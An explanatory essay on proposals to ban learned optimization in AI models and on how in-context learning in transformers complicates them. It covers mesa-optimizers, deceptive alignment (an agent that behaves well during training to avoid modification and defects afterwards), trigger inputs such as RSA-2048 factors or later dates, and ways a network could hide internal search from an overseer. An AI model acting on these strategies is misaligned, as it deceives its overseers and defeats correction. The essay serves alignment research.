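# Bans on learned optimization in AI models and the problem of in-context learning

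## What a ban on learned optimization would forbid

A learned optimizer is an optimization process that develops inside a machine-learning model during training. Some AI safety researchers consider such processes dangerous because a model that contains one may work towards an objective its developers never chose. Under some safety proposals, a model would be acceptable only if it contained no learned optimizer. This condition is hard to apply to language models, which adapt to every prompt, taking the task, the format and often new facts from the text. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which small networks trained on regression problems adapted in a way that approximates a standard optimization algorithm. A literal ban on learned optimization might therefore forbid almost every useful language model. Narrower bans on models that steer the world or plan far ahead might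 avoid this, provided somebody can tell which models they cover.

### Training, weights and learning from the prompt

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To find good values for the weights, a training algorithm, usually gradient descent, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next, and put the model to use. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. The temporary numbers it computes during the pass are called activations, and they depend on the input.

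A language model can learn a new task from its prompt after training has ended and its weights are frozen. Brown, Mann and colleagues showed this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by giving tasks purely as text to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. A prompt might read "cheese = fromage, bread = pain, apple =", and a model that continues with "pomme" has picked up both the task and the format from two examples, without any change to its weights. The researchers typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the prompt, and found that larger models gained more from them.

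In-context learning is a model's improvement on a task from material in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues described it as the inner of two loops. The outer loop is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights over an enormous range of texts. The inner loop runs inside the forward pass, where the network's activations come to reflect the current task. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still explains it this way.

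Brown and colleagues left open whether the inner loop learns a new task or only recognises one from training. The translation prompt could involve either, since a large model's training text contains plenty of French. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, though only experiments can characterise it fully. Its practical value is less in doubt. *CL-bench* (2026), a set of 1,899 test tasks, is based on the premise that real work often requires knowledge that was not in the training data, and that a model must therefore learn it from the documents it is given. A rule that removed this ability would make models much less useful.

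### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

A ban would most naturally use the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, strategies, policies or similar) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents within itself. Gradient descent fits this definition, with settings of the weights as its candidates and the training score as its objective. A planning algorithm fits it too. If gradient descent produces a network that runs a search of its own, the training algorithm is the base optimizer and the network is the learned optimizer. Much of the literature calls the learned optimizer a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

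Many things that look like optimization fall outside this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer searched among possible tools for the job, and the cap was the result. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* credits this example to Abram Demski and adds another, Filan's own liver. Without the liver his bank balance would fall, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance much, yet nobody would call it an optimizer of income. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same class as the cap, because training has pushed them towards low error but they generally do not search for anything themselves.

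So the definition depends on a network's mechanism, not its results. Evan Hubinger defended that choice in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two networks can give identical outputs throughout training even though one searches and the other applies rules of thumb, and they may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting that behaviour, or estimating how readily training produces networks that search, requires knowing how the networks work internally.

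Because of this choice, nobody can tell whether a network is an optimizer by observing its outputs, and the definition is too loose for anyone to tell by inspecting the network either. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that nobody had a formal specification of optimization. Filan had hoped for one that people could check against an algorithm's source code without running it, but in a later review of his post he wrote that he knew of none.

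Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention layers. At each position in the text, an attention layer scans the available positions, weighs them by relevance and mixes their information accordingly. This is arguably a search over candidates by a criterion. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research programme for newcomers to AI alignment, acknowledges that attention may technically meet the 2019 definition, but calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers. It would also be an unhelpful reading for a regulator to adopt, because a ban based on it would outlaw the transformer architecture.

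The same essay doubts that there is a clean line between more capable networks that search and those that don't. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who relies on habits formed over years of working through variations rather than working through them in that second. On this view, networks mix rules of thumb with fragments of search, and the share of search grows gradually from one generation of models to the next. If that is right, a yes-or-no rule needs a threshold for how much search counts as optimization, and the 2019 definition does not supply one.

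### Why a hidden objective is a worry

Gradient descent adjusts a network mainly according to its outputs and does not directly select the objective that an internal search uses. An objective that matches the intended one only on the training data will therefore do just as well in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of mazes in which every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things earn the same reward in all of them. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent competently navigates to a red object instead of a door.

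Worse, the mismatch may stay hidden for as long as anyone could correct it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The training algorithm can alter the agent only after the first two of five rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, its objective survives, and it reaches B three times. An agent that plans over all five rounds and has an accurate model of the set-up will therefore go to A until training ends, then to B.

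According to the paper, this requires three things. The agent's objective must extend across updates to the weights. The agent must model the fact that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. Without the first condition, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so it heads for B at once and the training algorithm can correct it.

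Whether training produces learned optimizers in the first place is a separate matter. Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model to show why it might. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possible policies. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search on the spot costs f(x) of them, and the rest goes into tuning ready-made responses, spread evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

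(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Made-up numbers show the effect. Let P be 1,000, and let a network capable of 10 bits of search cost 200. With a single kind of situation, pure tuning delivers 1,000 bits and the searching network only 810. With a hundred kinds, tuning delivers 10 bits to each, and the searching network 8 plus 10, or 18. In general one more bit of search is worth having whenever it costs fewer than N bits to build.

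"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that its model makes questionable simplifications, and the model doesn't cover whether gradient descent can find a network that searches. Still, in the model, the pressure toward learned search grows with the variety of the task, and predicting human text is about as varied as tasks get. The paper also names meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn, as the existing research that came closest to producing learned optimizers. A year later, Brown and colleagues used the word "meta-learning" for what GPT-3 does with its prompts.

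None of this showed that any particular model was dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of that time certainly did not contain dangerous learned optimizers. Two years later, Hubinger guessed on the AXRP podcast that most trained networks did no internal search, though when the host asked how many did, he first said he had no idea.

### Three rules

The 2019 paper closes by suggesting that if training tends to produce optimizers and this can be prevented, it may be better to build systems without them than to try to get the optimizers' objectives right. The paper adds that a model that does not optimize may also be less likely to push a slightly mistaken training objective to a harmful extreme.

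Treating the recommendation as a rule gives the broad ban, which forbids a model from containing any learned optimizer or internal search. Compliance with the ban could serve as an acceptability predicate, a yes-or-no property of a model chosen because it rules out catastrophic behaviour.

The authors mostly feared a narrower class of systems, optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. That description fits the red-door agent in a real building much better than a network that completes word lists. The corresponding restriction, the world-state rule, forbids a model from choosing its outputs for their effect on the state of the world.

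The horizon rule forbids a model from planning towards goals further off than a set limit. One reason for the rule is that deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the current round of training. Another is that long-term planning could make a learned optimizer more dangerous. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* identifies it as the ability that adds most to the danger, because a model without it probably could not carry out a takeover.

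### Three questions for every case

Applying any of these rules to an actual model raises three questions: whether the rule forbids the model, whether it should, and whether an overseer (whoever or whatever checks the model) could tell if the model breaks the rule.

Whether the broad ban applies to the translation prompt depends on how the network produces "pomme", which the output does not reveal. If the network generates candidate rules and keeps the one that best fits the two examples, it contains a search and the ban applies. The ban may not apply if the network recognises a translation exercise and uses its stored knowledge of French. The world-state rule and the horizon rule look easier to satisfy, because a network can complete the list by computing which word is likely to come next, without taking into account what a reader will do with it. A search over translation rules seems harmless,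 so there is little apparent reason for any rule to forbid it.

Engineers sometimes build optimization into a model deliberately. *MesaNet* (von Oswald et al., 2026) presents a language model whose layers solve a series of optimization problems as it processes text. In tests with models of up to a billion weights, it predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks, especially on tasks that required understanding a long context, but it used more computation each time it ran. The designers chose the objective of this optimization. A ban on learned optimizers alone might permit such a model, but the broad ban, which also covers internal search of any kind, would probably forbid it. Forbidding it seems misguided if the worry is about objectives nobody chose.

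A ban on search can also miss dangerous systems that don't search. On AXRP, the host raised the case of a giant lookup table that stores, for every possible input, the output a dangerous planner would have given. The table would do the same damage without searching. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce one, because it would have to record the results of search for situations far outside the training data, which takes an enormous amount of space. That reply is plausible for a complete table but weaker for the grandmaster's case, in which a network has absorbed enough of the results of planning to need little planning of its own.

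Most experiments that bear on whether an overseer could detect a violation use one or both of two techniques. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a model's activations. For the translation prompt, they might collect the activations from thousands of word lists, label each one French or Spanish, and see whether the classifier can recover the label on new lists. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe earlier studies that did this for sentence length and grammatical categories. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information, because a network may carry a fact in its activations without using it.

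Activation patching addresses that gap. The researcher runs the model on the French list and again on the Spanish one, then copies some activations from the Spanish run into the French run. If the output changes from "pomme" to "manzana", those activations help determine the language of the answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the technique as a way to verify by intervention which internal algorithm produces a behaviour.

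An inspector can read one part of a program correctly and still misjudge what the whole program does. The host of AXRP described a maze program with a variable named "my_utility", which stands for the longest path, and a function named "my_maximizer", which a careless programmer wrote so that it minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger agreed that the shortest path is its real objective, and that a tool that showed the names but not the workings would badly mislead an inspector. A probe for "utility" could mislead in the same way. Patching comes closer to the workings, but an overseer who wants to use it to find a search must first decide which activations would count as the candidates and which as the score.

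## The 2019 proposal to inspect predictors for optimizers

An overseer who could recognise a search inside a network could look for one during training as well as afterwards. Evan Hubinger proposed this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), an essay from research he did at OpenAI. In one version of his plan, which comes close to the broad ban, developers would train a model purely to predict, then inspect it to verify that it had learned no optimization procedure. Hubinger published the plan the year before GPT-3 showed how much a pure predictor can learn from its prompt.

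### Acceptable behaviour on every input

Hubinger took his notion of acceptability from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who mentored the work. It must be defined so that developers can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Requiring the model to always behave acceptably must also not make a hard task much harder. The standard is deliberately low, so a model that makes an honest mistake or does nothing interesting is still acceptable. A translation model could pick the wrong French word and be acceptable, but not if it slipped malicious code into a software manual.

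The obvious approach is to penalise unacceptable behaviour in the training score. Hubinger expected any safe system to do something like this, but he thought it insufficient on its own, because the score reflects average behaviour on the training inputs. Rare failures can slip through. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability at every step, that all values of this probability were equally likely beforehand, and that the model has behaved acceptably in all n steps of training. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in m steps of use is then

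m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand steps of use and about 50% over a million. Even these figures assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

A deceptive model would search its input for differences between testing and use. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but at the time nobody had found the factors. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains them would pass every test, because the testers cannot write that input. Once somebody publishes the factors, they might appear in the model's input during use. The date is a simpler trigger, since a model trained on web text could behave well until it reads something from a later year than its training data.

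In adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which the model fails, and the developers penalise the failures. The relaxed version lets the adversary describe an input without producing it, for instance as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". For the worst description the adversary can find, the penalty is

P(such an input turns up in use) × P(the model misbehaves, given such an input)

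If the two figures were 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, for example, the penalty would be their product, 1 in 40. Nobody can run the model on the missing input, so the second figure has to come from looking inside the model.

The overseer is, at its simplest, a person who can ask the model questions. The overseer remains unsure about a model unless it is transparent enough for problems to show. An opaque model therefore cannot win approval just because nobody has found anything wrong with it, but a perfectly safe model may also fail to win approval. Hubinger considered it most critical that there be a model that performs competitively, that training can find without great difficulty, and that the overseer can verify is acceptable.

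### A predictor with nothing to optimize

What the overseer should look for depends on whether the best models have to be optimizers. If they do, Hubinger suggested separating a model into its knowledge of the world, its optimization procedure and its objective, then checking that the objective is right. If they don't, developers could avoid the problem of objectives by training a "pure world model", a network that makes predictions but has no objective or procedure for pursuing one.

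Under the plan, the architecture would provide only for a world model, and training would be purely generative, meaning that the network learns to produce data like the data it has seen. People would then inspect the network to verify that it had not learned an optimization procedure anyway. Training could also reward the network for being easy to inspect. Since a world model takes no actions, a person would use the inspection tools to read its knowledge and would make the decisions. Hubinger questioned whether people working this way could compete with systems that act for themselves.

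A commenter on the essay asked how an accurate predictor could avoid optimizing. Suppose a model has to forecast Apple's share price on the day the company reveals a new iPhone, and the price depends on whether Apple's engineers have overcome some technical problem. A powerful enough model might itself search for solutions to the problem to estimate the engineers' chances. One reply was that such a model might use optimization and still have a passive relationship to the world. This is a reasonable defence, because the model searches through engineering designs but does not choose its forecast to move the share price. However, it replaces the broad ban with something like the world-state rule.

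Rohin Shah, who worked on the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, had a different doubt. He guessed that many ways of thinking intelligently do not divide neatly into a world model, a search and an objective. He later dropped the remark from the newsletter because he could not say clearly what bothered him. If his guess is right, an inspector could find no separate optimization procedure and approve a network whose optimization is spread through its other computations.

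Hubinger's essay also lists meta-learning among the hard cases. A guarantee about a trained model does not automatically extend to what the model learns later. The essay quotes a DeepMind technical report by Ortega and colleagues, who warned that meta-learning can arise spontaneously and that developers cannot easily control what the system then learns. A related worry is a model that is harmless now but would become deceptive given more time to think or more information about its situation. A long prompt can supply information and a new task, so an overseer who approves a language model before release would have to consider how every possible prompt might change its behavior.

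### Six conditions for the property

Hubinger came to prefer having the overseer check one property of the model directly, without an adversary describing inputs. Around 2020 he set out the conditions that such a property, the acceptability predicate, should meet. They use three statements, each true or false of any given model:

- S: the model is not catastrophic (for example, it is not deceptive).
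- A: the model has the chosen property.
- O: the overseer believes that the model has the property.

For the broad ban, A means the model contains no learned optimizer or internal search. S is a weak kind of safety that relies on ordinary training to make the model useful.

Checking S directly is difficult because a model that is already deceptive will try to hide its deception, and training it to look honest may only make it better at hiding. Also, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave deceptively. Hubinger therefore wanted a property that a model would lose before it became dangerous.

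The acceptability condition is that A implies S, meaning that no model with the property is catastrophic. The oversight condition is that S and O together imply A, meaning that if a model is not catastrophic and the overseer believes it has the property, then it does. The oversight condition does not cover catastrophic models, which might fool any overseer. Together, the two conditions exclude three of the eight possible combinations of S, A and O.

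Under the broad ban, an overseer would break the oversight condition by approving a harmless translation model without noticing that it searches through candidate rules. This mistake matters because the overseer was evidently checking for something other than search, and may miss search in a model that is closer to being dangerous. The 2019 definition of an optimizer makes such mistakes likely, because two competent inspectors could disagree about whether an attention layer searches.

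Training changes a model in small steps, so Hubinger also set conditions on the path training takes. Under the buffer condition, no single step may lead from an approved model that has the property to a catastrophic one. The two must be separated by a buffer of models that are still harmless but lack either the overseer's approval or the property. Under the oversight gradient condition, training must push any model in this buffer away from becoming catastrophic.

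The broad ban does well on the buffer condition. A model must be able to plan before it can deceive by planning, so there should be many harmless searchers, such as maze solvers, between a model with no search and a deceptive one. This is probably the best argument for making the ban broad, but the buffer is not guaranteed, because a small change in the weights can greatly change what the network computes.

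The gradient condition is harder to meet, because a network can reduce a penalty on visible search either by ceasing to search or by searching in a way the overseer doesn't recognise. A commenter on the 2019 essay raised this problem for acceptability in general. Hubinger agreed that it was a main concern but thought it solvable, since a model that is not yet deceptive is not trying to trick anyone, so the problem is ordinary overfitting. Language models make it worse. Learning from context improves text prediction, so if that learning involves search, the prediction score favours search at every step while the penalty discourages it, and a disguised search would satisfy both.

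The remaining two conditions are performance competitiveness and training competitiveness. Performance competitiveness means that the best model that has the property and passes inspection is not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model of any kind. Training competitiveness means that adding the check does not make training much harder.

The strongest objection that in-context learning raises to the broad ban concerns performance. If a model completes the French word list by comparing candidate rules, S is true but A is false. If most in-context learning works like this, the ban excludes nearly every good language model, and the models that pass inspection may only be able to recognise tasks from their training data. The ban's defenders can't attribute this loss to the need to exclude deceptive models, because Hubinger's comparison already leaves those out.

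A wide buffer requires the rule to exclude many harmless models, which hurts performance if they include the best ones. The broad ban gets its wide buffer largely by excluding harmless models that learn in context.

To keep training competitive, Hubinger wanted a property that requires as few and as simple findings from the inspection tools as possible, since the overseer would ideally check it at every training step. The broad ban makes this difficult because the overseer must establish that there is no search anywhere in the network, whatever the prompt. That requires an account of nearly everything the network computes, whereas one clear example would show that it does search.

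### Danger without search

Whether A implies S depends on how much S covers. The deceptive agent in the 2019 paper plans over several rounds of training to achieve an objective. If S rules out only agents of that kind, a model without internal search satisfies it almost by definition. But if S rules out catastrophic behaviour in general, A implies S only if a model can't be dangerous without searching.

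In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had already drawn a distinction between two kinds of optimization that shows how this could happen. A selection process examines many possibilities and picks one. A control process, such as a thermostat or a missile guidance system, moves towards its target at every moment without trying out alternatives first. Demski objected that the 2019 definition of an optimizer covers only selection. The broad ban has the same gap, so it would miss a system that, like a guided missile, can reach its target without searching.

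Demski applied the distinction between search and control to the inside of trained networks in 2020 and developed it in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021). In inner search, a network runs an optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. Inner control covers any strategy that steers effectively towards an objective, including a set of memorised interventions. He argued that two networks that steer equally well are equally concerning, whatever algorithm each uses.

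He also doubted that anyone could say where search ends. He described a range of methods that starts with brute-force search, then moves to searches with clever shortcuts and to Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. The range continues with calculus, which finds an answer directly, then decision trees, and ends with lookup tables. A small example shows why this range is a problem for a ban. Suppose a company earns 10x − x² by making x units. One network computes the profit for every x from 0 to 10 and picks the x with the largest profit. Another uses the fact that profit peaks where 10 − 2x = 0. Both networks choose x = 5. The broad ban clearly forbids the first and apparently permits the second, though both combine a goal with a model of the business to reach the same decision.

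A network can also make the red-door agent's mistake without searching. In a spacecraft landing game where the landing pad is always red during training, the network could learn fixed rules for firing the thrusters based on where the red ground is. If the pad is later blue and another patch of ground is red, the network would still land skilfully, but on the red patch.

Demski took seriously the case that a network that doesn't search is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is hard to see why a network would memorise highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. A network that has learned one bad habit is unlikely to learn others that serve the same bad end unless it represents that end and organises its behaviour around it. The landing network will miss the pad, but it won't act to prevent its retraining. These arguments make such a catastrophe less likely, but the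 example of the network that uses calculus weakens them, because that network does represent its goal explicitly.

Extending the ban to inner control would close the gap, but Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, pointed out that the term then covers any highly competent policy. Demski responded by adding a condition that an inner controller must not be totally myopic, meaning roughly that its goals must extend beyond its immediate output. Hubinger's leading candidate for the acceptability predicate was also myopia, rather than the absence of search.

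Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote the 2019 paper but did not always keep to its definition, as his remarks in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* show. In one exchange, Shah described three versions of the worry. In the most general, a system behaves badly in new situations in some arbitrary way. In the most specific, it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and objective. Shah worried most about the version in between, where the system behaves as though it had a goal of its own, whatever its mechanism. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted that he usually had this middle version in mind when he used the paper's term, although the term strictly required search. A ban on internal search therefore targets the most specific version and can miss the one that concerned both men most.

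### The dispute after GPT-3

In August 2020 these researchers argued over whether existing networks already contained learned optimizers, after an online post described the "spontaneous emergence" of learning algorithms. The networks in the post were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and they kept improving at new tasks after their weights were frozen. Demski at first took this as significant evidence that learned optimizers are common. If a reinforcement-learning algorithm had produced another one inside the network, the inner algorithm seemed more worrying to him than a thermostat, because it could adapt to new situations and find novel strategies.

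Shah replied that basic theory predicts this result. The underlying experiments used bandit problems, which resemble a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A sensible player tries several machines, watches the results and then favours the best. A network trained on many such problems learns to do the same, because it cannot tell which machine is best without trying them. Shah compared it to a network that plays the video game Pong and watches the ball to decide where to move the paddle. He thought the experiments provided roughly no evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm. He also could not imagine how an intelligent system trained this way could fail to learn, in the looser sense, while it ran.

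Nevan Wichers, another participant in the debate, had suggested that a simple rule might be enough to produce the behaviour. In a task where the system chooses between images, 90% of the time it could pick the image that had brought the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise it could pick one at random. A system following this rule would improve with experience without planning. Demski then revised his post to say that the experiments offered only a small amount of evidence. He still expected problems with learned objectives to be frequent, but now mainly because of the argument itself.

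Part of that argument was a weather example showing how ordinary prediction can gradually become learning. If rain always comes in spells of exactly two days, a predictor can store that fact. If rain instead makes rain more likely the next day, the predictor expects another rainy day after seeing one, which already looks a little like learning from a single example. If longer spells are also more likely to continue, its forecasts get better with every rainy day it sees. Finally, the pattern itself may change over time, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes follows a repeating cycle. A good predictor must then work out from recent days which pattern holds, and it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. The network does not obviously start to search at any point in this progression. Demski thought that at some level of complexity, a general method of adapting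 becomes easier to learn than all the separate patterns.

GPT-3 raised the same issue on a larger scale. Demski asked why improvement with frozen weights should be evidence of a learned optimizer in a game-playing network but not in a language model. He rejected the idea that sounding harmless makes text prediction exempt. A more serious difference was that the networks in the experiments were recurrent, meaning they carry an internal memory from one step to the next, while GPT-3 has only the text so far. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that a large enough network can recompute from the full text whatever a recurrent network would have stored.

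Another commenter offered a counterexample in which a player picks a secret number, announces a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, and later has to reveal the number. A recurrent network can remember the number, but a transformer that sees only the announcement cannot recover it. The commenter then conceded that the problem is solved if the transformer's input includes the random digits used to pick the number. Lack of recurrence is therefore a poor reason to exempt language models from a ban.

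Hubinger took the strongest position. He wrote that he had long thought language modelling met all the conditions for producing learned optimizers. He now also argued that the training algorithm can update a model only after the model has acted, so if acting well requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself.

Mikulik was not convinced by Hubinger's argument, because a training algorithm can update the weights after every observation, so anything the network learns between one step and the next could in principle go into the weights. The argument therefore required learning within a single step, and Mikulik did not see how anything that brief could count as learning. He asked everyone to stop using the word "learning", or to keep it for changes to the weights, and otherwise to describe concretely what the network does.

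Hubinger gave language modelling as an example. To continue a prompt well, a model has to work out what the writer is trying to do before it produces the next word. Mikulik accepted the example, and said that a model that produced original proofs from new mathematical definitions would certainly have to learn in the everyday sense. But it was not clear to him, before seeing evidence, that such a model must contain a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

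Hubinger and Shah had thus settled that language models learn from prompts, but not whether they do so by optimization. Hubinger's timing argument shows that the learning must happen inside the network, but not whether the network compares candidates or applies a rule. Later theory supports Shah's point that such learning is to be expected. In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) base a research programme in psychology on the result that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which make the best possible use of the evidence given what was likely beforehand. They cite Mikulik and colleagues, among others, for this result. But this kind of optimality is judged by a network's answers, which do not reveal whether the network searched for them.

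## Transformers that fit a model to the prompt by gradient descent

In very small transformers, researchers can read the learning procedure from the weights instead of inferring it from the answers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues worked out by hand which weights would make an attention layer take one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. They then trained a layer on such prompts, and its weights almost matched the ones they had worked out. They concluded that a trained transformer can be a learned optimizer in the sense of the 2019 paper, so their networks are a good first test of the broad ban.

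### One attention layer, one gradient step

Take a prompt with two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The second number in each pair is twice the first, so the right answer is 6. One way to find it is to assume that y = w × x and adjust w until the line fits the examples. The quantity to reduce is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size s replaces w with

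w − s × Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ

If w starts at 0 and s = 0.1, the errors are −2 and −4, and the sum is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. The step moves w to 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1. The prediction for the query is then 1 × 3 = 3, halfway from 0 to the right answer, 6.

An attention layer can produce the same number without computing w. From the token at each position, the layer computes a key, a value and a query. Its output at a position is a sum of the values at all available positions, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out, which gives linear attention, where the weight is just the product of key and query. Let each example's key be its x and its value be its y, let the query be 3, and scale the result by 0.1. The layer then outputs

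0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

The two methods agree for any examples. A gradient step from w = 0 gives w = s × Σ yᵢ × xᵢ, so the prediction for a query q is

(s × Σ yᵢ × xᵢ) × q = s × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × q)

The left side fits a line and then applies it to the query, while the right side is linear attention. The two sides differ only in the order of multiplication, even when x and y are lists of numbers and w is a matrix.

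A second layer can take a second step. In the hand-built version, the first layer also subtracts the line's new prediction from each y, so the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same operation to these remainders and gets 0.1 × (3 + 12) = 1.5. Adding this to the earlier 3 gives 4.5, which matches gradient descent's prediction after its second step, when w = 1.5. With this step size, every further layer halves the remaining distance to w = 2.

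It is debatable whether this is a search under the 2019 definition, which requires candidates and an explicitly represented objective. A single layer computes only a weighted sum, and neither w nor the squared error appears among its activations. A network with several layers fits the definition better, because the remainders do appear in its activations and each layer shrinks them, but it still never adds up the total error or compares two values of w. However, a reading strict enough to exempt these networks would come close to exempting gradient descent itself, so a usable ban would have to count them as searches.

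### The weights that training finds

The hand-built weights show only that a transformer could work this way. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. In most of their experiments, a prompt contained ten examples with ten input numbers each, and the hidden rule linking inputs to targets changed with every prompt. The layer therefore could not store the rule in its weights.

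On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions and their sensitivity to small changes in the query agreed almost perfectly with those of one well-tuned gradient step. Different algorithms can produce similar answers, but the trained weights also visibly matched the hand-built ones after a correction for scale, which does not affect what the layer computes. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well.

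The trained layer also failed on the same kinds of inputs as gradient descent. A step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. In the example above, multiplying every number by ten would move w to 100 in one step, although the right value is still 2. When the researchers used larger inputs than in training, the trained layer's errors rose along with those of gradient descent.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant in which every layer also transforms the inputs so that later steps converge faster. In networks with five different layers, the simple correction for scale no longer made the weights match, so the evidence rested more on behaviour. Adding softmax weakened the match but did not remove it. Adding the blocks of ordinary neurons that real transformers have between attention layers let a network fit sine waves by re-expressing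 the inputs and then fitting a linear model to the result. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Transformers trained only to predict the next item

The networks in the regression study were trained on regression problems, so it is not very surprising that they learned a regression algorithm. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token, which limits what the study shows about them. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence.

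Each item was a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix turned it into the next item, with some noise. In two dimensions, this resembles a clock hand that jumps by the same unknown angle at every tick. Predicting the next position requires estimating the angle from earlier jumps. Every sequence had its own matrix, so memorising one matrix would not help with another sequence. In harder versions, the network saw only part of each item, or the items followed a nonlinear rule.

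The attention construction needs an example's input and target at the same position, but in a sequence they come one after the other. The theory therefore predicted that an early layer would copy each item to the next position. The regression study had already found a sign of this copying in a two-layer network that received inputs and targets as separate tokens. The network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer did the copying.

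Probes confirmed the prediction. From the first layer's output at position 50, they recovered the item at position 49 almost perfectly, but did much worse on earlier items. When the network received only part of each item, the probes could recover the items at positions 46 to 49. This also fits the theory, because working out the full state takes several partial views. The first layer's attention went almost entirely to the current and previous positions.

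The later layers do the fitting, which the researchers first studied in linear networks that received the pairs ready-made. A single layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, they could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with an expression that had only 16 adjustable numbers and lose almost no performance, but they found the expression hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm.

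The researchers used probes to look for two quantities that their proposed algorithm should compute along the way. One was the next item in the sequence, which should become easier to read from layer to layer as the fit improves. The other was the current item, rescaled according to how the earlier items vary, which lets gradient descent reach a good fit in fewer steps. Both became easier to read in later layers and with more context, in both the linear networks and standard transformers.

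The algorithm's errors also matched the transformers' errors. As the context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as much as those of the algorithm run for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, without using the transformers' behaviour as a guide, so the tuning did not create the match.

The researchers also considered a rival explanation, the induction head, which is a circuit that finds the most similar earlier item and predicts whatever followed it. This lookup needs softmax to pick out one item sharply. From the second layer onwards, replacing a softmax layer with a linear layer trained to imitate it barely changed performance, provided each item was a long enough list. So the later layers were probably not doing a lookup. The first layer, which does the copying, did need softmax.

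Some of the best evidence comes from a mistake the networks made. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks regression examples written out as a sequence. For the pairs used above, the sequence would be 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. Copying each item to the next position produces the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). The line that best fits all four has w = 1.04, so the prediction for 3 is 3.12 instead of 6. The networks improved as they received more examples but fell short of the best possible result, and the researchers traced the shortfall to such false pairs. Training a special token to separate the examples helped considerably. The shared mistake is stronger evidence than a shared success would be, because many algorithms can solve a regression problem but few would make this particular mistake.

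The researchers drew one more prediction from their theory. If a transformer needs many layers to approach the best fit, a layer that computes the best fit directly should improve it. They built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. At each position, it finds the w with the smallest squared error on all the examples so far, plus a small penalty on large values of w. In one dimension the solution is

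w = Σ yᵢ × xᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + penalty)

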